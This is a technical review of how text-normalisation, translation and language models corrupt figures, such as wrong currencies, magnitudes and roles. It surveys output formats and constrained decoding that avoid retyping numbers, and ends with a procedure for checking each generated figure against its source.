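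They trained two designs on these data. In one, a network proposed readings for each item and a language model chose among them. The other, a sequence-to-sequence model with attention, took an item and the three words on either side as characters, then output the reading word by word. The table gives their accuracy in English, with the number of test items in parentheses.

| Design | Everything | Money | Measures |
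|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals and language model (deeper version) | 99.3% | 89.2% (37) | 94.4% (142) |
| Sequence-to-sequence | 99.7% | 97.2% (36) | 98.6% (142) |
| Sequence-to-sequence, about 1% of the training data | 99.6% | 97.2% (36) | 95.8% (142) |

The overall scores are high largely because about 93% of the test items were ordinary words, which the system leaves alone, or punctuation, which it usually treats as silence. The money score of 97.2% reflects one error in 36 amounts, too small a sample for a reliable rate. Larger tests of the sequence-to-sequence design gave 96.5% on 312 amounts and 95.5% on 471 amounts that had not occurred in training, or roughly one wrong reading in every 20 to 30 amounts.

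Russian scores were lower, at 84.2% for money and 88.3% for measures with the full training data. They are harder to interpret because Russian numbers and units change their endings with the grammar of the sentence. Most of the first design's Russian number errors had the right number in the wrong grammatical form, which a listener could still understand.

The more serious errors were fluent readings with the wrong meaning. Besides changing £900 million to euros, the systems read "2 mA" (two milliamperes) as "two million liters" and, in Russian, 750 volts as 750 hectares and 16 gigabytes as 16 hours. Sproat and Jaitly suggest that this happens because neural networks group words that appear in similar contexts, which is normally a strength. Units and currencies all tend to follow numbers, so a network may learn that some unit belongs there but produce the wrong one. They did not test this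 explanation directly.

A later study of the same data, Pramanik and Hussain's *Text Normalization using Memory Augmented Neural Networks* (2018), suggests that rarity contributes to these errors. Their network, which had an external memory, read 88.5 million Croatian kuna as yen. The kuna had occurred only once in its training data. They then duplicated sentences with rare units of measurement until each unit appeared 100 times, and the unacceptable errors in measures disappeared. Duplicating numbers above a million helped less, reducing the unacceptable errors in plain numbers from three to two. One number in their list of errors, 14356007, lost a zero and became 1,435,607. More examples may therefore help with units more than with long strings of digits, although these counts are very small and the experiment did not cover currencies.

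### What the finite-state filter fixed

Sproat and Jaitly also tried to block such errors with a finite-state filter, a compact set of rules that generates the permitted readings of an expression. For "24.2kg", it permits "twenty four point two" followed by "kilogram" or "kilograms". The filter works alongside the sequence-to-sequence model as follows:

1. The software compares the written item with the rules. If nothing matches, the network continues alone.
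2. If the item matches, the rules produce a list of permitted readings.
3. As the network writes, the filter gives an infinite cost to any word that would depart from those readings.
4. A large reward for finishing a permitted reading discourages the network from stopping early, for example at "five" instead of "five pounds".

This is an early example of constrained decoding, in which rules limit what a model may write next. The grammar had about 150 lines and drew on lists of about 450 English money and measure expressions, which took far less work than writing a complete rule-based system. The table shows the grammar's effect on the model trained with less data.

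| English test | Money, without and with filter | Measures, without and with filter |
|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 97.2% → 100% | 97.2% → 99.3% |
| Sentences chosen for money and measures | 96.5% → 97.1% | 97.9% → 99.1% |
| Expressions absent from training | 95.5% → 95.5% | 96.1% → 97.9% |

The filter restored the missing "pounds" in £5 and corrected the reading of 11 billion AED from "eleven billion danish" to "eleven billion dirhams". It did not improve results on unfamiliar amounts of money, mainly because the rules did not match the way those amounts were written. In three cases with Indian rupees, such as "Rs.149", the rules did match but the system still produced "six". Sproat and Jaitly suspect that the network's candidates never included the right answer, so the filter could not select it.

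In Russian, the filter appeared to lower accuracy on unfamiliar amounts from 83.2% to 79.6%. Most of the apparent losses, including those on measures, came from faulty reference answers or from ungrammatical source text that the reference had silently corrected. The English result for unfamiliar amounts of money is a more useful warning that a filter protects only the notations its developers anticipated.

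### Fewer errors, but worse ones

Sproat later argued that AI could not claim success until it solved "boring" problems like this one without rules. Zhang, Bartley and colleagues (2023), in *A Chat About Boring Problems*, replied by giving the task to GPT-4. Their prompt contained examples of every common type of expression, and they took the most frequent of 20 answers. They compared GPT-4 with Kestrel on 7,551 sentences.

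| | GPT-4 | Kestrel |
|---|---|---|
| All errors | 108 | 174 |
| Unsuitable format, but original still clear | 64 | 143 |
| Unrecoverable errors | 9 | 1 |

An unrecoverable error prevents the listener from working out what was written. For example, GPT-4 read the catalogue number "cd 004913" as 404913. Kestrel's only such error was reading "9/11" as "nine elevenths", which GPT-4 avoided.

GPT-4 made 38% fewer errors in total but nine times as many unrecoverable ones. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good result, because unrecoverable errors affected only about 0.1% of the sentences and some left clues to the original. In one of the nine, GPT-4 turned a badly punctuated amount in rupees into "more than ten crore". A crore is ten million, so the number was right, but the currency was missing. The group points out that "crore" still suggests South Asia. But several countries in the region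 count in crores, so for someone entering the amount in a ledger, this is still numeric corruption.

The total also counts an awkward date the same as a wrong amount. GPT-4's 66 fewer errors may well make it the better choice for a voice assistant, but anyone who needs exact figures should give more weight to the nine. The comparison is incomplete because the group looked for errors only where GPT-4 and Kestrel disagreed, so a mistake that both made would not appear in either column.

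### How translation systems handled numbers in 2021

Wang and colleagues made test templates by selecting sentences from COVID-19 documents and Wikipedia and removing the number from each. They then filled the gaps with random numbers in 25 formats that varied in length and in the position of the decimal point. The formats covered four capabilities: integers, decimals, separators, and numerals (numbers written wholly or partly in words, such as "100.01 million").

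The tests covered two unnamed commercial systems, A and B, and a group of research models, R, translating in both directions between English and each of German, Chinese, Tamil and Nepali. A translation passed if its number equalled the original, whether written in digits or words.

System B had the highest published average, 90.4%, against 80.6% for A and 77.8% for R. But B did not support Nepali, which was by far the hardest language for the other two. Without Nepali, the averages put A first:

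| Capability | System A | System B | Research models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integers | 99% | 96% | 97% |
| Decimals | 98% | 93% | 91% |
| Numerals | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| Separators | 97% | 90% | 87% |
| All four | 96% | 90% | 89% |

Numerals were hardest for all three, probably because numbers appear less often as words than as digits in training text. Separator scores depended on the language pair. A and B passed every separator test between English and Chinese, which use the same punctuation in numbers, but only 83% and 80% of those from English to German.

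Nepali has its own digits, so a system translating into Nepali may have to convert a number that it could copy unchanged into German. From English to Nepali, system A passed only 18% of the integer tests, and in one of them it changed 670 confirmed cases to 70,700. From Nepali to English, the research model failed every separator test. Scarce training data cannot be the whole explanation, because Tamil also had little training data and had the best results of all.

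One sentence in the tests gave the total of a remittance as "ninety thousand six hundred thirty-eight dollars and forty-seven cents". Both commercial systems translated it into Chinese with the wrong amount. Arranging the digits by place value shows what happened:

| | Ten thousands | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Ones | Currency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 9 | 0 | 6 | 3 | 8 | dollars |
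| System A | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 | 8 | dollars |
| System B | – | 9 | 6 | 3 | 8 | yuan |

Chinese has a separate word for ten thousand, so 90,638 is "nine ten-thousands, zero, six hundreds, three tens, eight". The English phrase has no word for the empty thousands place. System A moved the 6, 3 and 8 one place to the left, which filled the empty place, and repeated the 8 at the end. The result, $96,388, is $5,750 too high but looks normal.

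System B left out the zero and the word for ten thousand, which reduced the number to 9,638. It also replaced dollars with yuan. At roughly the 2021 rate of 6.5 yuan to the dollar, the recipient would expect about $1,500 instead of more than $90,000. The Chinese sentence then gives the 47 cents as US cents, so a reader could notice that the currencies conflict, whereas nothing in System A's sentence looks wrong without the source.

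Both outputs also fall into more than one class. System A dropped one digit and repeated another, and System B dropped a digit and changed the currency. Anyone counting errors has to decide whether to count System B's translation as one corrupted figure or two errors. Counting corrupted figures is simpler, and the individual changes can go in a separate note.

### What language models changed in 2025 and 2026

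Tang and colleagues tested nine models on translating ten types of number taken from real business texts in Chinese and English. The best model, GLM-4-9B-Chat, translated 97.2% of the numbers correctly into Chinese and 96.2% into English, averaged over the types. Ordinary decimals had become easy, and the models averaged about 99% on them in both directions. Large units such as "billion" were the main weakness, with the models averaging 81.9% into Chinese and 78.0% into English.

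Chinese groups large numbers by ten thousand (万) and a hundred million (亿), while English uses thousand, million and billion. To translate 134亿, a model has to turn 134 hundred-millions into 13.4 billions, which moves the decimal point one place. Tang and colleagues gave six systems a Chinese sentence about a company's accounts that contained four such amounts.

| System | Revenue: $100 billion | Net profit: $50 million | Assets: $350 billion | Cash: $13.4 billion |
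|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | correct | correct amount, attached to revenue | correct | correct |
| TowerInstruct 7B | correct | correct | $35 billion | $1.34 billion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | $10 billion | correct | $35 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Llama 3.1 70B | correct | $500 million | correct | correct |
| Llama 3.1 405B | correct | correct | $3.5 trillion | correct |
| Qwen 72B | correct | $500 million | correct | correct |

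Seven of the eight wrong amounts are off by exactly a factor of ten, and the other, the $3.4 billion, lost its first digit. Even the largest model, with 405 billion parameters, overstated the company's assets by more than $3 trillion. *NUMCoT* (2024) had found a similar weakness when models converted between number words and digits. Most errors came from misjudging a digit's magnitude, as when a model took a 6 in the hundred-millions place for billions.

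Conversion between units of scale follows fixed rules, so ordinary software can do it. Tang and colleagues had a model match the amounts in the two texts, then used software to correct the mismatches. This raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on large units from 74.3% to 95.6% in translation into Chinese. Telling the model the conversion rules raised the score only to 76.8%.

Small models still mishandled separators in 2026. In *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, Kaye (2026) tested five models with up to about 8 billion parameters on English and German. The best, Qwen3 4B, scored 92.2% on numbers into German and 87.9% into English when simply asked to translate. TowerInstruct 7B, trained specifically for translation, scored 74.0% and 66.5%. These scores also penalise format changes, so they understate how often the amount itself was right.

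As one example of a change in format only, Kaye cites a model that wrote 17/02/2014 as "seventeenth February two thousand twenty four". The paper describes the value as correct, but the year has changed from 2014 to 2024. Whether the error came from the model or the paper, it shows how easily a one-digit change goes unnoticed when a number is written in words.

Translation errors can also change the units in questions used to evaluate language models. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* describes a Danish version of a law question that first gives the area of a tract as 200 acres and later as 200 hectares, which is about two and a half times as large. In a Danish mathematics problem, 2 miles became 3 km. This changes the numbers used to calculate the answer, although 3 km would be a reasonable approximation in conversation (2 miles is about 3.2 km).

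Large models now have less trouble with unfamiliar digits. *The Effect of Scripts and Formats on LLM Numeracy* (2026) reports that they can reliably convert most of the world's numeral scripts into standard digits. Most smaller open models scored near zero on most scripts but did better on widely used ones such as Devanagari, the script used for Nepali. The 2021 failures in Nepali are therefore a poor guide to how current large models perform, although converting a number on its own is easier than translating a sentence that contains one.

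*Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 leading systems were close to the maximum score on standard translation tests. Its own benchmark contains 3,456 difficult inputs in 109 languages, each with specific rules that a correct translation must satisfy. It does not focus on numbers, but its rules could test them, for example by requiring the remittance to come out as 90,638 US dollars. Tang and colleagues and Kaye tested older or smaller models on numbers, so neither study can supply an error rate for the strongest systems of late 2026, which probably make far fewer of these errors.

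### Wrong context and wrong calculation in financial summaries

Summaries add further ways to go wrong, because a summariser selects figures from different places and often calculates new ones. *Characterizing Multimodal Long-form Summarization* sorts the errors it found in summaries of companies' annual reports into four types:

- **Fabricated number:** one summary gave net income of $39 million for 2018 and $33 million for 2017, and the annotator found no exact source in the report.
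- **Arithmetic error:** one summary gave a company $600 million in unsecured term loans, but the report listed loans of $300 million and $250 million, which add up to $550 million.
- **Rounding error:** the model rounded a figure incorrectly.
- **Context mismatch:** the equivalent of a role error.

The lead author checked the figures in each of three models' summaries of 20 reports. The published percentages fit samples of 247, 252 and 122 figures, which gives an approximate number of errors for each model.

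| Type | Claude 2.0 | Claude 2.1 | GPT-4 | Errors in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context mismatch | 2.43% | 1.59% | 3.28% | 14 |
| Rounding error | 0.40% | 1.19% | 1.64% | 6 |
| Arithmetic error | 1.21% | 0.40% | 0% | 4 |
| Fabricated number | 0.81% | 0.79% | 0% | 4 |

Figures in the wrong context were more common than invented ones for every model, and GPT-4 invented none in this sample. The totals are less certain, because the paper's text gives overall error rates of 6.48%, 3.97% and 5.74%, but the rows add up to 4.85%, 3.97% and 4.92%. The difference is about five errors, which the four types do not account for. With only 28 classified errors, the order of the less common types could easily change in a larger sample.

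A figure that does not appear in the source may have been derived from it. Of the numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries that were absent from the reports it summarized, 86.36% came from operations such as rounding, subtraction or calculating a rate of change. A checker has to repeat the calculation before calling such a figure wrong.

Context mismatches can be harder to judge. In the paper's example, a summary says marketplace subscriptions "represented 89% of 2018 revenue". The source report gives 89% of total revenue for both 2018 and 2017, so the summary omits a year but appears to be correct. An annotator who counts such omissions as errors will find more role errors than one who does not.

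## Choosing an output format that does not retype the figure

Most of the errors described so far can occur only because the model retypes the figure, which extraction and labelling often don't require. In *position output*, the model outputs a location in the source and software copies the text from there, as it does with a tagger.

### One sentence in five formats

Suppose a model has to find the growth rate and the two revenue amounts in this invented sentence:

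Revenue rose 4.2% to $52.1 million from $50.0 million

The table gives the correct answer in five formats. "O" marks a word outside any answer, and "I" marks a word that continues the answer from the previous word.

| Format | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Whole sentence with tags | Revenue rose {GROWTH 4.2%} to {CURRENT $52.1 million} from {PRIOR $50.0 million} |
| Extracted spans only | GROWTH 4.2%; CURRENT $52.1 million; PRIOR $50.0 million |
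| Tags only | O O GROWTH O CURRENT I O PRIOR I |
| Numbered markers with tags | #0 O #1 O #2 GROWTH #3 O #4 CURRENT #5 I #6 O #7 PRIOR #8 I |
| Start and end positions | GROWTH 13 to 17; CURRENT 21 to 34; PRIOR 40 to 53 |

Tagging the whole sentence and extracting the spans both require the model to retype all three figures. The other formats contain no figures from the source, but they have other weaknesses.

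If the model outputs only tags, it has to keep count of the words without writing them. If it drops the first "O", every later tag moves one word to the left, and the current revenue becomes "to $52.1" instead of "$52.1 million". Software can catch this particular mistake because the answer has eight tags for nine words.

Character positions require even more exact counting. Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) point out in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that a language model reads tokens and has no direct access to character positions, so the positions it gives are informed guesses. They cite one research group that asked for character positions, got inaccurate ones and went back to asking for the text itself. In the example, an answer of "21 to 26" instead of "21 to 34" would again cut off "million".

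With numbered markers, the model doesn't have to count words. Before the model reads the sentence, software puts a marker in front of each word, as in "#0 Revenue #1 rose #2 4.2%". The model then only has to repeat the marker next to the right tag. It can still repeat the wrong marker, but no marker can introduce an amount that is missing from the source.

### How often the formats failed with mT5

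*Transforming Sequence Tagging Into A Seq2Seq Task* (Raman, Naim and colleagues, 2022) is the most thorough comparison of these formats. It tests 14 formats on seven public datasets with mT5, the multilingual version of T5. Four datasets are in English only, and the other three bring the total to seven languages. Most of the texts are short requests and questions. In "Add Kent James to the Disney soundtrack", for example, the model has to label the artist and the playlist.

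The group trained mT5 on the multilingual datasets in two ways. Joint training used examples in every language. The zero-shot setting used only English examples, and the model was then tested in all the languages. The table gives results for the base model, which has 580 million parameters. A mismatch is an output that does not align with the input, and an example counts as fully correct if the model found and labelled every span.

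| Format | Mismatch, zero-shot | Mismatch, joint | Fully correct, zero-shot | Fully correct, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence with tags | 43.2% | 6.1% | 45.6% | 76.2% |
| Tags only | 29.7% | 8.5% | 48.7% | 76.6% |
| Markers with tags | 0.02% | 0.01% | 57.8% | 81.2% |
| Extracted spans only | 23.2% | 1.4% | 54.7% | 83.7% |
| Markers for extracted spans only | 0.09% | 0.03% | 66.3% | 86.3% |

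Markers almost eliminated mismatches and made the model more accurate. The accuracy scores in the last two rows cannot be compared with those above them, because a model that writes only the extracted spans has less text to get right.

The high zero-shot rates come almost entirely from languages missing from the training examples. The paper's averages for all 12 test sets and for the nine non-English ones imply that the whole-sentence format altered about 0.7% of English examples in the zero-shot setting and 0.8% after joint training. For extracted spans, the zero-shot rate was below 0.6% in all three English tests but reached 79.8% in a Hindi test and 66.9% in a Thai one. Someone who extracts English text with a model trained on English should therefore expect a rate nearer 1% than 43%, though even 1% could be too much in a ledger with thousands of entries.

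Larger models did not reliably solve the problem. In the zero-shot setting, the mismatch rate for whole sentences rose from 32.1% with 300 million parameters to 47.8% with 1.2 billion, then fell to about 21% in the two largest models. After joint training, the rate fell from 6.2% in the smallest model to 3.8% in the largest. With the marker format, it stayed at or below 0.11% except in the largest model (13 billion parameters), where it reached 0.68% in the zero-shot setting. Markers gave the highest accuracy at every size.

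For the whole-sentence format, Raman and colleagues counted any added, dropped or altered word and did not report how many of the changes involved numbers, so these are not rates of numeric corruption. Some changes did involve numbers. For example, given "name a science fiction film from 1961", a model that wrote out extracted spans returned the year as 1960. The texts are also much shorter than financial prose, averaging roughly 7 to 20 words, while the FinCausal passages average about 40 and contain more figures.

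The comparison also favours markers because the group checked the two kinds of output differently. It compared repeated sentences word by word but only counted the markers in marker outputs, so an answer with the right number of markers could pass even if one was wrong. In one error, the model wrote marker 5 for a request whose words had markers 0 to 4, which software could easily reject. In another, it used a valid marker but labelled "skies" instead of "clear" in "are there clear skies tonight". The accuracy scores do include such errors, and on those scores markers lead by five percentage points after joint training.

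Markers lengthen the input from an average of 14.8 tokens to 25.2 in these datasets, but they shorten the output by more, from 58.3 tokens to 25.2. Raman and colleagues warn that markers would probably slow down a system that reads a long text and extracts very little from it. The software also needs a rule for what gets a marker. In financial text, a single marker for "$52.1 million" would be sensible, so that the model cannot select the digits without the scale.

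A plain tagger is the other obvious choice, but the evidence on its accuracy conflicts. In the English tests by Raman's group, a tagger built on multilingual BERT got 69.3% of examples fully correct, compared with 76.5% for mT5 with markers. Jia (2026) found the opposite in *From BERT to T5*, a student report on finding names of people, places and organisations. BERT scored 84.7 and T5 scored 68.1 on F1, which combines the share of predicted spans that are correct with the share of correct spans that the model found. Jia's T5 wrote only tags, which was the weakest basic format in the English tests by Raman's group, and it sometimes produced irregular or incomplete sequences. A user choosing between a tagger and markers would benefit from trying both on their own documents.

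### Pointer networks

A pointer network is built to output positions in the source text. Nayak, Sharma and colleagues (2022) designed one for the FinCausal data in *A Generative Approach for Financial Causality Extraction*. An encoder reads the passage, and a decoder produces cause-effect pairs one at a time, giving the start and end positions of each cause and each effect. To choose each position, the network applies softmax over the tokens in the source, whereas an ordinary decoder applies it over its whole vocabulary. A pointer network therefore could not have written $9.50 for the Auris Medical notice, which does not contain that amount.

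The best versions had exact-match F1 scores of 0.743 on the 2020 data and 0.775 on the 2021 data, so roughly a quarter of the answers were not exactly right, even though every word in them was copied faithfully. Many of the errors were probably small, because the spans averaged 17 or 18 tokens and one misplaced boundary makes a span wrong under exact match. When Nayak and colleagues scored the tokens individually, F1 was 0.874 and 0.892. The strongest tagger they reran scored slightly lower on exact match, at 0.710 and 0.761.

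A pointer network needs its own architecture and training examples with marked positions, so a user cannot get one by changing an existing model's prompt. Some older designs, such as CopyNet and pointer-generator networks, learn what *RecaLLM* (2026) describes as a "soft" copy distribution over the source. This makes copying more likely, but the decoder can still generate other words, so these designs do not give the same guarantee as a pointer network.

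### Constraints on form and constraints on value

Constrained decoding works with an existing model. At each step, software sets the probability of every token that would break a given set of rules to zero, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) describes. Whether this protects a figure depends on those rules.

Many developers use a JSON schema, which lists the fields an answer must have and the type of value each one takes. A schema might require a field called "current_revenue" that holds a number. Software that enforces this schema would reject an answer that omits the field or gives a word instead of a number, but it would accept 52.1, 50.0 or 9.5, because all three are numbers.

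A digit-by-digit grammar could enforce a stricter format, such as a dollar sign, two digits, a decimal point and one more digit. This would exclude "$521" and "52,1", but it would still allow the model to change $52.1 to $59.1, because both fit the pattern. The finite-state filter for speech avoided this problem because its rules generated the permitted readings from each source expression.

*Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (Štulc and Drchal, 2026) explains why enforcing a JSON format does not guarantee exact copying. A context-free grammar, the kind that describes JSON, cannot require the output to repeat the input if the developer fixes the grammar before seeing that input. In the paper's experiments, models were asked for a JSON list of spans, each with a few words of copied context so that software could locate it. The software could not find 8.5% of the spans in the input. Enforcing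 the JSON format with a grammar reduced unusable answers from 0.54% to 0.01%, but 9.2% of the spans still could not be found in the input.

A JSON schema can protect the value if software rewrites the schema for each document. The schema can limit a field to a list of permitted values, so a program could find every figure in the source and allow only those strings. For the example sentence, the list for a revenue field would be "$52.1 million" and "$50.0 million". If the program misses the right figure, the model has to choose a wrong one or leave the field empty.

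### Constrained decoding to strings in the source

LogitMatch, the method that Semin and colleagues propose, needs no such list. The model writes a JSON answer, and the software changes the rules as it goes:

1. Outside the field for the extracted text, the model writes freely or follows an ordinary schema.
2. At the start of that field, it may write only a token that occurs in the source.
3. After that, it may only continue with the text that comes next in the source, or close the field.

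The software has to compare characters as well as tokens, because the model may split a figure into different tokens when it writes than when it reads. A rule that allowed only the source's tokens could block a correct copy.

An example with invented probabilities shows what the constraint can and cannot do. Suppose the model is writing the current revenue and has reached "$5". It gives "1" a probability of 0.45, "2" a probability of 0.30 and "0" a probability of 0.25. Without a constraint, it would most likely write "1" and produce an amount that is not in the source. Only "2" and "0" follow "$5" in the sentence, so the software removes "1" and rescales the rest:

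P("2") = 0.30 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.55

P("0") = 0.25 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 0.45

If the model picks the more probable token, it writes "2" and goes on to the correct $52.1 million. If "0" were more probable than "2", it would write $50.0 million, the previous revenue. The constraint would then have turned a copying error into a role error, which a search for the figure in the source would not reveal.

The rule also accepts parts of figures. "$52" and "$52.1" are exact strings from the source, but both are the wrong amount. For financial work, the software should allow a span to start or end only at the edge of a complete figure, including its currency and scale.

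Štulc and Drchal instead apply the constraint to the whole-sentence format. At every step, the model may only copy the next piece of the input or write a permitted tag, and it cannot finish until it has copied the whole input. Because software tracks the model's place in the text, it can also identify which occurrence of a repeated amount the model has tagged. LogitMatch cannot distinguish identical strings, which matters if a report gives $50.0 million as both revenue and debt.

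The tests covered six open models and six datasets, none of them financial. Without the constraint, 34.6% of the outputs failed to reproduce the input. With it, only 56 of 255,312 outputs failed (0.022%), all because a model ran out of space or never finished its reasoning. The constraint did not measurably slow the generation of each token, but it also did not make the models better at choosing spans. On four of the six datasets, asking the same models for a JSON list gave more accurate results, partly because constrained tagging selected too much text. On a set of news stories, 12.8% of the spans from constrained tagging had the right label but the wrong boundaries, compared with 3.7% of those in the JSON lists.

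Copying the whole input also takes time. On a set of long legal passages with few answers, constrained tagging produced 3.6 times as many tokens as the JSON lists when the models did not reason first. Both constrained tagging and LogitMatch require control over the model's token probabilities. If a service returns only text, its users have to rely on markers, or on a schema that lists the permitted values if the service supports one.

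The software also has to apply the constraint at the right moment. In *When Copying Is Hard*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked models to reproduce passages exactly from contracts, scientific articles, program code and random key sequences. Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters succeeded in 51.9% of cases on average. In one key, a model changed "IPv" to "Ipv". DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the strongest of the three other models tested, reproduced 56.0% of the contract clauses exactly.

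A simple rule that allowed only text consistent with the source left the average almost unchanged, at 51.6%. It scored zero on contracts, probably because it interfered with the JSON that had to surround the clause. The group's own method, CopyGen, learns when to start and stop copying, and it raised the average to 70.3%. However, many of the original failures were not copying errors. After further training on the contract task, the smallest model improved from 5.7% to 90.1%, which suggests that it had mainly needed practice in choosing where a clause begins and ends and how to present it. A figure of a few tokens should be easier to copy than a clause, but *When Copying Is Hard* does not test figures separately.

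*Constrained Decoding* (2026) found that constrained models consistently did better than unconstrained ones given the same prompt and expected format, contrary to some developers' worry that constraints make answers worse. The weaker results for constrained tagging don't contradict this, because they came from comparing two different formats.

### Placeholders for figures in free text

A summary or a translation cannot consist of positions, because the model has to write new sentences. Placeholders offer a way to keep the figures out of its hands. Software replaces each figure before the model reads the text, and puts the original back afterwards:

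- **The model reads:** Revenue rose PCT1 to AMT1 from AMT2
- **The model writes:** Revenue reached AMT1, up PCT1
- **Software restores the figures:** Revenue reached $52.1 million, up 4.2%

As long as the model reproduces the placeholders, it cannot change a digit, a currency or a scale. It can still omit one, repeat one or swap AMT1 with AMT2. Software can catch omissions and repeats by counting the placeholders, but counting does not catch a swap, which is a role error and leaves the count unchanged. For a translation, the software would also need to format each figure for the target language, for example by writing 4.2% as 4,2 % in German.

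The main drawback of placeholders is that the model does not have access to the values, so it cannot round AMT1, calculate the difference between AMT1 and AMT2 or determine which is larger. If the source text were only "revenue was AMT1, compared with AMT2 a year earlier", the model would have no basis for choosing between "rose" and "fell".

*Financial Numeric Extreme Labelling* (Sharma, Khatuya and colleagues, 2023) tested a BERT tagger that assigns accounting labels to figures in company reports. The tagger's macro-F1 score, which averages F1 over all labels and weights rare and common ones equally, was 47.1 with the original numbers. The score fell to 46.2 when the same symbol replaced every number, and to 40.6 when a pattern showed only each number's shape, so that 54.3 became XX.X. Hiding the values altogether therefore lowered the score only slightly, presumably because the surrounding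 words usually identify the label. The experiment did not involve putting figures back into generated text, so it did not measure how often placeholders are lost or swapped.

### XBRL labelling with FLAN-T5

If the task is to label figures that software has already found, the model does not have to write the figures or their positions. The best example is labelling figures in XBRL, a reporting language for business data. The US Securities and Exchange Commission requires public companies to attach standard XBRL labels to the figures in their reports. Sharma and colleagues collected 142,922 labelled figures from annual reports, with 2,794 different labels.

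Khatuya, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter-Efficient Instruction Tuning of Large Language Models For Extreme Financial Numeral Labelling*, trained FLAN-T5 on these data. Their system, FLAN-FinXC, works in three steps:

1. The input contains an instruction, a sentence from the report and a question that names one number in it.
2. FLAN-T5 writes a description of the label, such as "aggregate dividends paid during the period for each share of common stock outstanding". If the number needs no label, it writes "Other".
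3. Separate software compares this text with the official descriptions of all the labels and picks the closest.

The figure stays in the report, so nothing FLAN-T5 writes can alter it. The last step also makes small copying errors in the description harmless, as long as the right label is still the closest match.

FLAN-FinXC chose the right label for 90.0% of figures, compared with 76.8% for the best earlier system. Its macro-F1 was only 66.2 because it did less well on rare labels. The label descriptions helped a good deal, since FLAN-T5 labeled only 73.1% of figures correctly when trained to write the short label names instead.

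Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *XBRLTagRec*, had access only to the public part of the data, on which they measured 83.5% for FLAN-FinXC. Adding a step in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly chose among the ten closest descriptions raised the result to 86.2%, which still left about one label in seven wrong.

Some of these mistakes would seriously mislead a reader of the accounts. One report stated that another company, Bard, had paid the reporting company $121 million towards a legal settlement. The correct description was an amount awarded "from other party", but FLAN-T5 generated "to other party", so the figure was unchanged but labelled as money paid instead of money received. In another case, the model changed dividends "paid" to dividends "declared". Khatuya and colleagues found that about 60% of the wrong descriptions shared most of their words with the right one. Some labels in the data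 are easy to confuse, such as one that ends in "Before Adjustments After Tax" and another that ends in "After Adjustments Before Tax".

### Errors that no format prevents

All these methods leave the model to decide which figure answers the question. If it gives positions 40 to 53 for the current revenue in the example sentence, the software will copy "$50.0 million" exactly, but the answer will be wrong. Markers, pointer networks and constrained decoding allow the same mistake. Even when the model selects the right place, the output will be wrong if the figure is already wrong in the source.

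Position output also requires the source to contain the figure in the form the user needs. A speech transcript may contain "thirty five cents", which a system has to turn into $0.35, the reverse of the text-to-speech task in the previous section. Antonova, Bakhturina and Ginsburg (2022), in *Thutmose Tagger*, tried to do this with a tagger instead of a sequence-to-sequence model. Their tagger keeps each spoken word, deletes it or replaces it with a fragment from a fixed list, with 2,127 entries for English. For example, "one hundred thousand" becomes "1", "00" and ",000", and software joins the fragments into 100,000.

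The comparison system, Duplex, uses a T5-based decoder. It turned "thirty five united states cents" into "35 usd", a hundred times too much, and changed Air Canada 773 to 777. The tagger got both right but made similar errors. It wrote "twelve thousand seventy one" as 120071 instead of 12071, and it turned five million Croatian kuna into "5 million million czk", which repeats "million" and changes the currency to Czech koruna. The code for the kuna was too rare to be in the tagger's list of fragments, and mistakes in matching spoken words to written ones had produced faulty training examples.

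For Russian, Antonova and colleagues checked by hand for errors that destroyed the meaning of the original.

| Type of expression | Examples | Errors by Duplex | Errors by the tagger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole numbers | 8,352 | 18 | 7 |
| Money | 1,005 | 7 | 10 |
| All types tested | 17,242 | 45 | 37 |

The tagger made slightly fewer errors overall but slightly more with money. Both systems got digits wrong in about 0.3% of sentences in the standard English test and about 3.1% in a harder one. This tagger could still drop, repeat or replace part of a figure because it assembled figures from fragments instead of marking them for software to copy.

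## Checking each generated figure against its source

When a model has retyped figures, software can compare each one with the source before anyone relies on it. This comparison is also useful when the model outputs positions, because that output can still contain role errors.

### The procedure on a short earnings report

1. Find every figure in the output, including figures in words, such as "half a million". Set aside page numbers, product names and other numbers that are not amounts, but keep the years, because they show which period a figure describes.
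2. Split each figure into its value, currency or unit, scale and sign, and note its last decimal place. "£6.2 million" becomes plus 6,200,000 pounds, to the nearest 100,000.
3. Do the same for every figure in the source.
4. For each output figure, look for a source figure with the same unit and sign, and the same amount after any rounding. If the request allowed conversions or calculations, try those too.
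5. Compare the words around the two figures, which should describe the same item, company and period.
6. Accept the figure if steps 4 and 5 both succeed. Otherwise replace it with the source's figure, if only one fits, or send it to a person.

Suppose the source is this invented passage:

> Revenue in 2025 was £48.3 million, compared with £41.7 million in 2024. Operating profit was £6,238,000 and net debt fell to £12.4 million. The tax charge was £1.4 million, compared with £1.1 million in 2024.

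A model summarises it as follows:

> Revenue was £48.3 million in 2025 and operating profit was £6.2 million. Net debt fell to €12.4 million. The company spent £2.9 million on new equipment. Its tax charge for 2025 was £1.1 million.

| Generated figure | Same characters in source? | Same amount and currency? | Same item and year? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £48.3 million, revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accept |
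| £6.2 million, operating profit | No | Yes, after rounding | Yes | Accept |
| €12.4 million, net debt | No | Amount only | Yes | Repair |
| £2.9 million, equipment | No | No | No | Send to a person |
| £1.1 million, 2025 tax charge | Yes | Yes | No, it is the 2024 charge | Send to a person |

A plain text search would get two of the five figures wrong, rejecting the rounded operating profit and accepting the tax charge from the wrong year. Step 4 accepts the operating profit and catches the wrong currency and the invented amount, but only step 5 catches the tax charge.

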